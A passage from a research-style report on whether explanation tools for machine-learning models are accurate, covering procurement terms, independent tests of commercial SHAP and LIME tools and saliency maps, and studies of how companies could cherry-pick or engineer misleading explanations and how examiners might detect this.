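Four of the five documents call for explanations that people can understand, and only one calls for evidence that the reasons are right. That one comes from US consumer credit, where the law explicitly requires accurate reasons. The European template repeats the AI Act's phrase "clear and meaningful". Five documents are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that buyers copy the standard in the law that applies to them.

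A supplier still shouldn't assume the other terms permit false explanations. A court could well decide that a false account isn't "meaningful", or that a list of the wrong features doesn't help a buyer understand an output. But the buyer would first have to find out that the explanation was false and then argue about what the contract implied. If the contract named a test and a passing score, the buyer could reject the product before paying for it.

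### What happens inside companies

Early buyers mostly used explanations to help their engineers debug models, rather than to serve the people affected by the decisions. Bhatt and colleagues (2020) found this when they interviewed people at a range of organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. A tool that had proved useful for debugging could later be used for compliance without anyone checking whether it suited that task.

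That study describes the market of six years ago, and there is little newer research on purchasing.

The best recent evidence, from large US banks, is fairly encouraging. FinRegLab reports that a few banks have put their choice of explanation method through formal model review, and that many more did substantial testing before choosing. Some banks have automated systems that check an explanation tool's accuracy on each model. They introduced these systems in response to earlier regulatory guidance on subjects such as refusal letters, which suggests that regulatory pressure can make buyers check whether explanations are accurate. The CFPB withdrew its circulars on refusal letters in 2025, so banks may now have less reason to maintain the systems.

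These findings have limits. FinRegLab drew on discussions with banks about their own practices and doesn't say how many banks it means by "some". The working group's members were Citibank, Fifth Third, JP Morgan Chase and Synchrony, which have far more specialists than a small lender.

Public documents show very little about what most other private buyers ask for. A template doesn't show how many buyers use it, which optional clauses they keep or what they add in negotiation. Vendors may also share test results privately. According to FinRegLab, some routinely give banks detailed reports on their models, including the results of compliance and validation tests, while others share much less to protect their intellectual property. If a vendor's website has no accuracy test, the vendor may have shown one to every customer or never run one. The public terms fit the earlier prediction that buyers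 seldom ask for accuracy, but they can't confirm it for private contracts.

### When the buyer lacks the model

A company can be legally responsible for an explanation that it lacks the means to check. When US banks use a vendor's model, they are still responsible for complying with the law and must answer to examiners for the model. FinRegLab notes that smaller banks often turn to vendors because they lack staff and technology, and the same shortages make it hard for them to oversee the vendor.

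The records may also be incomplete. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes automated decisions as the product of a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, often spread across several organisations. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but they may not record the model version, settings, thresholds or any later processing that shaped the result.

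These gaps can invalidate even a simple perturbation test. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in March using a vendor's model, the vendor updates the model in June, and the applicant challenges the decision in October. The lender still has her data and score, but if it changes the input named in her refusal letter and reruns the model, it will be testing the June version, which may treat that input differently. A proper test requires the March version with its original settings, and a vendor willing to run it.

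A lender that buys its scores may also have no model file to give to an explanation tool. It could still have the tool's vendor train a surrogate model on its records of applicants and scores. The reasons in the lender's letters would then describe the surrogate rather than the model that produced the scores. Products like Fiddler's seem to make this possible, though that doesn't show that any lender does it.

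US bank regulators recognise that vendors may withhold information. FinRegLab reports that the regulators allow banks to look for it elsewhere, add their own controls, choose another vendor or join other banks in examining a vendor. Joint checks might give small banks more influence over a reluctant vendor, but each bank would remain responsible for its own use of the product.

The European Commission template deals with the problem through audits. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year, or after a substantial change to the system, and may appoint an independent auditor. The buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds that the supplier has broken its obligations. A small public body might hesitate to spend that money on a suspicion. The auditor checks compliance with the contract, and so has no clear standard for testing whether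 explanations are faithful unless the buyer has written one in.

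## How have explanation tools performed in independent tests?

Some commercial explanation tools reliably pick out inputs that drive a model's decisions, while others do little better than chance. The best evidence comes from a 2023 study of tools for US lenders, but the researchers didn't reveal which company's tool did well. Saliency maps for medical images have a worse record, although some of the tests measured whether a map marked the disease rather than whether it reflected the model.

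### Four reasons each for 3,000 refusals

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools from seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. FinRegLab ran the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, who also worked on the earlier model of a lender and its regulator. The researchers knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools for consumer lending.

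A national credit bureau supplied data on just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The researchers built four models to predict which applicants would default within two years. The two simple models, a logistic regression (the traditional kind of credit-scoring formula) and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. The two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), used all 652 available inputs. The complex models predicted better, scoring 0.86 and 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.80 and 0.82 for the simple ones.

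The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of defaulting, according to XGBoost, was above 10%, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name the four inputs most responsible for each refusal, because refusal letters typically give up to four reasons. Five of the seven companies completed this task, and the researchers also ran four open-source tools on it.

Six of the nine tools used SHAP. Three companies' tools and one open-source tool selected the four inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, which are the inputs that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. One company's tool and one open-source tool ranked SHAP values by size, whether positive or negative. The remaining company's tool and two open-source tools used LIME.

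Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two tests that don't require knowing them. The nearest-neighbour test finds a real applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model would approve this neighbour, something other than those four inputs must have mattered. Like a sufficiency test, this test keeps the named inputs and lets the rest vary, but it uses real applicants, which avoids impossible combinations of inputs.

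The perturbation test changes the four named inputs in the applicant's favour, where possible, and measures how far her predicted risk of default falls. The researchers repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random, to see how well a tool would do if it used no information about the model.

| Inputs named by | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: change in predicted risk | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: change in predicted risk |
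|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, the tools that used positive SHAP values beat random inputs every time on both tests. LIME did badly, with its inputs beating random ones in 78% of the comparisons on the neighbour test and only 56% on the perturbation test. With the worst LIME tool, the model would have approved 42% of the neighbours, so random inputs would have been better.

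LIME did much better on the logistic regression, perhaps because it explains a model by fitting a linear formula, and a logistic regression is already close to linear. It beat SHAP on the perturbation test for that model, but SHAP did better on the neighbour test. The tests agree on the complex models, so the case against LIME is much stronger there.

The tools that ignored the sign of SHAP values also performed poorly on complex models. The model would have approved between 15% and 24% of their neighbours. Ignoring the sign could cause this. Suppose late payments raise an applicant's predicted risk by 4 points and a long credit history lowers it by 6. A tool that ranks factors by size alone puts the long history first, and so gives one of her strengths as the main reason for refusing her.

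A vendor could fix this fault with a small software change, but a lender that knows only that a product "uses SHAP" can't tell whether the product has it. Using a simple model doesn't protect the lender either. For the logistic regression, one of these tools selected inputs that, when improved, *raised* the predicted risk by 8 points.

### Correlated inputs

The neighbour test can pass a false reason. In the earlier postcode example, many people with short credit histories live in the areas the model penalises. The model would therefore refuse many of the applicant's neighbours too, which would make the false reason look reasonably good.

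The perturbation test would catch this mistake. Blattner and colleagues also made the test stricter by comparing each named input with the other input most closely correlated with it. On the complex models, the inputs named by the positive-SHAP tools changed the prediction more than their closest correlates in every comparison, while LIME's inputs did so only 56% of the time.

Improving the right inputs still seldom reversed a refusal. On the complex models, improving the inputs named by the positive-SHAP tools turned 13% of refusals into approvals, compared with 3% for LIME and 2% for random inputs. Many of the applicants were far above the cut-off, and a single input rarely has much effect in a model with hundreds. Blattner and colleagues conclude that a named input should be understood as one of a group of related inputs that must improve together to have their full effect.

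Two accurate tools can also give the same applicant different reasons. On the complex models, pairs of positive-SHAP tools agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four inputs, and pairs of LIME tools on only 0.3. Blattner and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between accurate tools disappears when they group similar inputs, such as different measures of card balances. But sorting the inputs into 14 kinds of information raised the agreement between positive-SHAP tools to only about 2.3 out of four.

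Sorting them into just four types of loan raised it to 3.1, but also raised the agreement between the LIME tools to 2.4, although those tools had almost no inputs in common. Some of the apparent agreement therefore comes from having so few categories.

### What a lender could learn from the study

A lender couldn't use these results to choose a product. The researchers replaced the companies' names with codes and changed the codes between sections, so readers can't follow one company from task to task. They did this to protect the companies' anonymity and confidential methods, and some companies might otherwise have refused to take part.

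The study showed that good and bad products were being sold together, as in Akerlof's model, with two of the five companies' tools in the weaker group. Because the results were anonymous, they didn't help buyers tell which tools were which and gave customers little reason to leave. This fits the earlier prediction that poor tools survive alongside good ones, though a single study can't show whether the weaker tools later lost customers.

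The study helps a lender ask a vendor better questions, such as whether the tool uses LIME and, if it uses SHAP, whether it ranks only the positive values. The lender could also run both tests on its own model, since neither requires knowing the true reasons. Tool quality depended mainly on the method. The lender might not need to pay for accuracy, because the best methods included a free one and the open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones.

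FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the same project, reports that no tool was best at every regulatory task. A tool that does well on refusal letters may not be the best choice for finding out why a lender's model refuses more minority applicants, or how the model behaves when the economy changes.

The companies' results may make the market as a whole look better than it is. Taking part was voluntary, so vendors with poor tools had reason to stay away. Those that took part knew researchers would check their answers, and some completed tasks beyond what they normally sold. On the other hand, the credit bureau insisted on hiding the names of some inputs, so the companies couldn't use their knowledge of lending as fully as they would for a client.

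Even for the most accurate tools, Blattner and colleagues could show only that the named inputs mattered more than random or correlated ones, not that they mattered most, because the true reasons were unknown. Their models had also been tested and revised much less than a lender's would be. Results were more mixed when companies explained models they had built themselves. The named inputs mattered more than their closest correlates in 62% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model.

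The researchers tested whether a tool had found the right inputs, but not whether a lender would describe those inputs accurately in the letter. Few of the companies offered to write those descriptions, and the hidden names would have made them difficult to test anyway. A tool could therefore pass every test in the study and still contribute to a misleading letter.

Public tests of commercial explanation tools seem to have been rare since then. The closest example is a medical study of saliency maps, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which included a research prototype from an unnamed vendor. The researchers altered chest X-rays so slightly that radiologists had trouble identifying the altered ones. The prototype's accuracy, measured on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above, fell by 8.6%, but its saliency map stayed the same.

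If a map stays the same when the model's answers change, it may have little to do with those answers. Zhang and colleagues chose the alterations deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen with ordinary X-rays. The result would help a hospital even less than the FinRegLab study would help a lender, because the only commercial system tested was an anonymous prototype.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

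Researchers had known for years that a saliency map can be largely independent of the model it is supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, until the networks had lost everything they had learned. A map that depends on what a network has learned should then change completely.

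Maps made from plain gradients or with Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM to show finer detail, also stayed the same.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but can only guess the labels of new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network had learned from real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

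These maps can look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. People expect a bird classifier to base its answer on the bird, so a map that outlines the bird looks right regardless of what the classifier used.

Integrated Gradients, another popular method, multiplies gradients by the picture itself, so the bird remained visible in the map even after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network. But the signs of the values were scrambled, so the map no longer showed which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. Someone looking only at the bright areas would have missed this change.

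Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the weight test on chest X-rays, and Adebayo was among the authors. They applied eight methods to two sets of images, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia, and used four criteria:

- whether the map marks the diseased area
- whether it changes when the weights are random
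- whether a second model, trained in the same way, gives a similar map
- whether a model with a different design gives a similar map

All eight methods failed at least one test. Five failed the weight test on the images of collapsed lungs, and two failed it on the pneumonia images.

Arun and colleagues averaged the areas that experts had marked in earlier images and used the result as the map for every patient. This map contained no information about the individual patient or the model, yet it marked the diseased area as well as or better than seven of the eight methods on both sets of images. Only XRAI, which highlights whole regions rather than single pixels, did significantly better. But XRAI failed the weight test on both sets, so its maps were among those that depended least on what the model had learned.

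The last two criteria are weaker tests of faithfulness, because two equally good models can rely on different parts of an image, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that explanations need not match across models but consider some stability desirable.

The two studies also disagree about Guided Backpropagation, which failed the weight test in 2018 and passed it in 2020. Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomising the weights changed its maps at least as much as switching to another patient's image did. Chest X-rays look similar, so this may have been an easy standard, though XRAI still failed it.

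Later work confirms that a test's result can depend on how the tester measures change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the map built into a new image model hardly changed after randomisation by one common measure, with a similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical. But the tenth of the image ranked most important before randomisation overlapped with the tenth ranked most important afterwards by only 11%, about what chance would produce. The paper concludes that the first measure is unreliable for smooth maps of this kind.

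Researchers still publish methods that do badly on the weight test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces a method called SplitLRP, reports that randomising a network's last three layers left the method's ranking of pixels almost unchanged. The paper also notes that other researchers have criticised tests that randomise a network from the top down. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can depend on the model's weights, and so pass the test, but still be uninformative.

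### Does marking the disease make a map faithful?

Hospitals might prefer a simpler test of whether a saliency map marks what a radiologist would. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. They compared these outlines with maps from seven saliency methods and with outlines by a separate group of radiologists.

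Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven tools tested, but its maps overlapped with the original outlines 27% less, on average, than the other radiologists' outlines did. The gap was 76% for lung lesions, and Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, complex in shape or in several places. It did better than the radiologists on two of the ten findings.

The model was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, but the brightest point on the map fell on a device only 36% of the time. The map may have been wrong, or the model may have recognised patients with devices from something else in the image, in which case a faithful map should point elsewhere. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is responsible for a poor match.

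The same uncertainty affects more recent results. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports that a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without being told which method had produced them. Only 37 marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. The maps came from an older type of model that the researchers were trying to improve on, and that model may have relied on the wrong parts of the scans. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) suggests that better models may not solve the problem.

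Developers can also train a model to produce maps that match the disease better, without making the maps more faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) examines one such technique on brain scans with tumours. After the extra training, the score for restoring the highlighted areas to a blank or blurred image improved from 0.73 to 0.78. But the score for deleting them worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third measure stayed at 0.57. The paper recommends reporting how well the maps match the disease separately from how much the model relies on the highlighted areas.

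Some developers still report only how plausible their maps look. For *PulmoX-Net*, a model that classifies lung disease, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps, gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, and found that 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected area. All 100 maps came from images that the model had classified correctly, so clinicians didn't assess how convincing the maps look when the model is wrong. An edge detector or an average map might also have scored well, but the review included neither for comparison.

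*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies a stricter procedure, made up of three tests, to chest X-ray models. The first compares each map's overlap with the diseased area to its overlap with shifted and random boxes, which guards against maps that succeed just by highlighting the middle of the chest. The second compares the map with radiologists' outlines. The third covers small patches of the image one at a time to see whether the highlighted ones affect the model's answer. Every model that combined images with language failed at least one test, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

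Covering part of an image can itself confuse a model, as the earlier experiments with grey, blurred and noisy fillings showed. Testers can avoid this with vision transformers, a newer type of network that reads an image as a set of patches, by making the network skip a patch instead of filling it in. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, recommends this method but notes that it is not yet common in medical imaging. Some of the poor results for saliency maps may therefore reflect how researchers tested them.

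### Removing 3 inputs or 82

With tabular data, too, it can be unclear whether a bad result comes from the explanation or the test. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) audited SHAP and LIME on data about malnutrition in Madagascar in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They set each tool's top-ranked inputs to average values and measured how the model's prediction changed. For an XGBoost model, the fidelity score was about 0.62 whether they replaced 3 or 82 of the 83 inputs, and it was the same for SHAP and LIME.

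They blame the model, which had become so confident that the score could no longer distinguish good explanations from bad. But the score has a more basic problem. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k inputs)| / |f(x)|

where f(x) is the model's original prediction. Ralinirina and colleagues write that a score near 1 means that removing the top inputs noticeably shifted the prediction. By the formula, it means the opposite: if the prediction doesn't move at all, the fraction is zero and the score is a perfect 1.

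The published results match the formula rather than the description. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the average change in the prediction, which should be larger when nearly all the inputs are removed.

| Model | Tool | Shift after replacing the top 3 | Shift after replacing the top 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | SHAP | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| XGBoost | LIME | 37.8% | 38.0% |
| Random forest | SHAP | 14.2% | 24.3% |
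| Random forest | LIME | 12.5% | 24.3% |
| Neural network | SHAP | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Neural network | LIME | 1.6% | 26.6% |

This changes which tool does better on the neural network. Ralinirina and colleagues say that LIME's top three inputs were important to the network, but replacing them moved the prediction by only 1.6%, a tenth of the shift for SHAP's top three. The audit also averages fidelity and stability into a Trust Score, which for the neural network is 0.81 for LIME and 0.73 for SHAP. If fidelity is scored in the right direction, SHAP leads by about 0.47 to 0.43, so a buyer who relied on the published score would have chosen the less faithful tool.

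For XGBoost, replacing three inputs moved the prediction by 38%, and replacing 79 more made no further difference. Both tools may have found the only inputs that mattered. But any three inputs might have had the same effect, as Ralinirina and colleagues believe, in which case the test can't show whether either tool works. Replacing three random inputs would have helped settle this, but the audit didn't include that comparison. The FinRegLab study did, so its poor results for LIME are evidence against LIME. The audit is also very small, with 253 records and only 30 in the test of explanations.

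One result does point to a faulty explanation. For some records where XGBoost's confidence in its prediction was near 100%, SHAP gave every input a value of zero, leaving the explanation blank. SHAP's stability score for this model was still 0.98, the highest in the audit. The score measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that stays blank counts as perfectly stable.

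## Can a company choose or engineer the explanation it shows?

A company can run several legitimate explanation methods and show the result it likes best. This takes little skill, and everything the company says may be true of its model. A company can also engineer an explanation by deliberately building a model, or a surrogate, that makes a standard method give a misleading result. Researchers have done both with public data, which shows that companies could do the same but not how many do.

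### Methods that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on the same models. One model was a neural network that used seven inputs to classify criminal defendants as high or low risk. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each. On news articles, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words.

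Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies said which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In about a third of their answers, they cited general merits of a method, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better. People who choose by intuition are selecting for plausibility, even if they don't mean to mislead anyone. If a model relies on something odd, such as a postcode, they will tend to discard the explanation that reveals it.

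Only 14 of the participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness. The "vast majority" of data scientists that Greene and colleagues cited are the first two groups, only 12 people in total.

Even two versions of SHAP can explain the same model differently. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, trained a neural network to detect fraudulent online payments. They explained it with DeepExplainer, a SHAP program for neural networks, and KernelExplainer, which works with any model. On a sample of 200 payments, the two programs' rankings of the inputs had a correlation of only 0.49. A bank that reports only that it "uses SHAP" therefore hasn't disclosed which version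 it chose, though that choice can change the explanations it gives.

But the two explanations weren't equally good, because DeepExplainer's rankings varied widely from sample to sample. Across 30 resamplings of the data, they scored 0.50 for consistency, where 1 is perfect. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between samples, about the same as DeepExplainer's correlation with the rival program. It also did little better than chance on faithfulness when judged by its top five inputs. A bank that tested DeepExplainer on this model would have had good reason to drop it, so some disagreement comes from bad methods that testing can rule out.

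### Picking a true but convenient explanation

Other disagreements remain even when every explanation is correct. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou show the results of ten counterfactual programs for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One program found no answer. Of the other nine, one changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 inputs, including sex.

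A lender could switch between programs like these until it found an explanation it liked. It could also adjust one program's settings, or rerun a program that uses random numbers until the answer was convenient. Some programs let the user list which inputs an explanation may mention. If the lender leaves sex off that list, no counterfactual will reveal that the model discriminates by sex. Goethals and colleagues point out that the explanation is still technically correct, because the lender would have approved the applicant with, say, a higher income.

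They suggest several motives, including hiding unfairness, shifting blame after an accident and steering customers towards whatever earns the company most. In one scenario, a lender discriminates through its explanations alone. It advises the applicants it prefers to make a small, achievable change, and gives the others advice they can't follow. An audit of the model's decisions would find nothing wrong, because the model treats both groups alike. All these scenarios are hypothetical.

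It is hard to say when choosing an explanation becomes cheating. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, propose that a company needs a fixed rule for ranking explanations, and that it cherry-picks if it shows any but the top-ranked one. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Five changes would each have got her the loan.

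| Change that leads to approval | Inputs changed | Distance from her real data |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 more income, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| €1,000 more income, permanent job, one year older | 3 | 1.025 |
| €10,000 more income, male, two years older | 3 | 1.470 |
| €5,000 more income, permanent job, five years older | 3 | 1.500 |
| €5,000 more income, male, permanent job, five years older | 4 | 1.803 |

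If the lender's rule is to change as few inputs as possible, it must show the woman the change in the top row, which reveals that the model uses gender. But the lender could look at the list first and then announce that it puts all the inputs on a common scale and ranks explanations by distance. The change in the second row then has the shortest distance by a narrow margin, and the explanation no longer mentions gender. Both rules are standard in the field, and an auditor who reran the lender's stated procedure would get the same explanation the woman received.

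US lenders have less freedom to choose which reasons they give for refusing credit, because the refusal letter must include every principal reason. But if a lender omits one and the others are true, an examiner still has to discover the omission.

### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

A company can go further and search for a surrogate that hides a particular fault. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program generates many short lists of if-then rules that imitate a black-box model. It scores each list on how often the list agrees with the model and on the gap between two groups in the list's rate of favourable predictions. From the lists whose gap was no more than half the model's, they picked the one that agreed with the model most often.

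| Prediction | Gap in the model | Gap in the surrogate | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women and men | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The surrogate for reoffending disagrees with the model on about one person in four, so a careful buyer would probably reject it. The surrogate for income is more worrying because 91% agreement sounds respectable, yet the other 9% could include many of the women whom the model treats worst. The researchers ran an auditing program on the income model and its surrogate, and it ranked gender as the second most important input to the model and the least important to the surrogate.

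Explanations of single decisions were even easier to fairwash. The rule list had to match the model's decision about one woman and look fair among people similar to her. At the strongest setting, the program found such a list, with no gap, for every one of the 2,634 women to whom the model had given the unfavourable prediction. But matching a single decision is a very low standard. A tester who also compared the rules with the model's decisions about the people most similar to the woman would be much more likely to notice the trick.

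In these experiments, the surrogates tended to agree with the model slightly less often on new people, which might have made them detectable. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, that a fairwashed surrogate can also justify a model's later decisions about other people, and can even carry over to other models. They expect detection to be difficult in practice.

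### Models that behave differently under test

The explanation tools LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a real record, and many of these copies describe people who could not exist. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that such copies are easy to recognise. A dishonest company could therefore build a model that applies a biased rule to records that look real and a harmless rule to the rest. The tools learn mostly from the altered copies, so they would describe the harmless rule.

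They tried this with models that decided purely by race or, for a set of German loan applicants, purely by gender. The altered models still made biased decisions about real people, but LIME and SHAP attributed those decisions to innocuous inputs.

The same weakness affects partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To find the value for age 20, the plotting program sets every customer's age to 20, leaves the other inputs unchanged and averages the model's predictions. A 60-year-old with 40 years of driving experience becomes a 20-year-old with the same 40 years of experience.

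In an invented example, a motor insurer's model predicts 0.20 claims a year for real 20-year-olds and 0.12 for the average customer. To plot the effect of being 20, a program sets everyone's age to 20 and averages the predictions. Only a quarter of the resulting records look realistic, and the model gives those 0.20. If the insurer makes the model return 0.093 for the unrealistic records, the average is 0.12. Being 20 then appears to make no difference in the plot, although every real 20-year-old still gets 0.20.

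Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, altered a model using almost 100,000 French motor insurance records. The plot for driver age became nearly flat, and the plot for the vehicle's value was also flattened, while the predictions for real customers hardly changed. Age was easy to flatten because it is closely correlated with driving experience, but the method also worked on simulated data with correlations of only 0.3, where the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions.

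In an article for the Wharton business school, Huang and Hooker call the result "interpretability arbitrage", because the plots satisfy regulators and boards while the decisions stay the same. They describe the work as a study of insurance pricing, but the model predicted how often drivers would file claims, and the published experiment didn't calculate any premiums. Since insurers base prices partly on expected claims, a hidden age effect could well affect what customers pay.

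Insurers have a reason to care how these plots look. According to Xin and colleagues, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners says in its guidance that insurers filing rates using tree-based models should supply plots of how each input relates to the prediction.

An insurer might be able to get a flat plot for age without tampering with anything. If age raises the predictions for some customers and lowers them for others, the two effects can cancel out in the average, and the insurer only has to choose that plot over a more detailed one.

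### When the provider and the recipient want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for settling disputes. A loan applicant may want an explanation so that she can challenge a refusal, but the lender would prefer that nobody could. The lender also writes the explanation, and it has no incentive to reveal anything she could use.

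The lender also has a lot of freedom because it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference group and the model itself. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations for the same prediction could differ. A lender could therefore change its explanations by switching to an equally accurate model, and an examiner would struggle to argue that the lender had picked the wrong one.

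They also claim that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Without one, an applicant can't easily show that the lender's reason is wrong if it came from a recognised method.

This argument is strongest when several reasons are each partly true. If a bankruptcy and a recent default were each enough for a refusal, an applicant can't prove that the bankruptcy was a false reason. But an explanation can still be false even when a decision has no unique true reason. The earlier letter blamed credit history, which the model ignored, so it is wrong however one divides up the model's score. Bordt and colleagues accept that testers can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model. Their case is therefore strongest against trusting the provider to choose among the consistent explanations.

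The conflict of interest also varies. Developers debugging their own model gain nothing from misleading explanations, and several different explanations may help them find more faults. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants its explanations to help the doctors who use it. Bordt and colleagues regard post-hoc explanations as useful in such cases. Shared interests remove the motive to mislead, but the explanations remain ambiguous. Participants in Krishna and colleagues' online study had nothing to gain from a misleading answer, yet they often chose between explanations by intuition.

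Interests can also diverge later. Goethals and colleagues imagine medical institutions or device makers choosing explanations that hide their own part in a surgical error. A lender's interests may even depend on the true reason for a rejection. Rejecting a reliable borrower because of a clerical error loses the lender business, so it should be happy for her rejection letter to identify the mistake. It has no such reason to tell her that the model counted her gender against her.

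Giving applicants more than one explanation would reduce the lender's power to choose. A woman who saw all five rows of the earlier table would notice that three of them involve being male.

### Could an examiner tell?

An examiner with access to the model might still catch a dishonest company, and the evidence partly supports this for tampering. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) presents a test called AXE, which judges explanations without running the model on unrealistic inputs. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), researchers recreated the attack by Slack and colleagues, and AXE always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. But that attack targets LIME and SHAP, and a company that knew about AXE might design a different one.

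Tampering can also be detected from the plots themselves. A partial dependence plot averages one curve per customer, and when Xin and colleagues drew every curve, the altered model's odd behaviour became visible. A band covering the middle 80% of the curves revealed much less. Xin and colleagues assume that regulators can't read the company's code. An examiner who could read it might find the switch between the two rules directly.

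Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's outputs for groups of real customers, such as age bands. In the invented example, the model's output of 0.20 for real 20-year-olds would stand out against the average of 0.12, whatever the plot showed. The comparison wouldn't prove that the model used age, since young drivers also have less experience, but it would give the examiner a reason to ask whether it did.

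A company might also change its model's answers during an audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses an auditor who already knows the right answers for some cases. This knowledge limits how much unfairness the company can hide, provided the company doesn't know which cases those are. Someone examining a lender could do something similar by collecting decisions from applicants and checking whether the lender's model reproduces them.

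Bordt and colleagues think an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but an examiner who ignores the explanations can't tell whether a letter told an applicant to fix the wrong thing, or whether a lender gives one group worse advice than another.

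Cherry-picking is much harder to detect than tampering. Hinns and colleagues considered auditors with different levels of access, from the explanations alone to the full procedure, and found that detection was extremely limited even with full access. On standard measures of quality, the ordinary variation between valid counterfactuals was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. AXE's success doesn't contradict this, because AXE's task was to separate correct explanations from false ones, and a cherry-picked counterfactual is true. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than detection after the fact.

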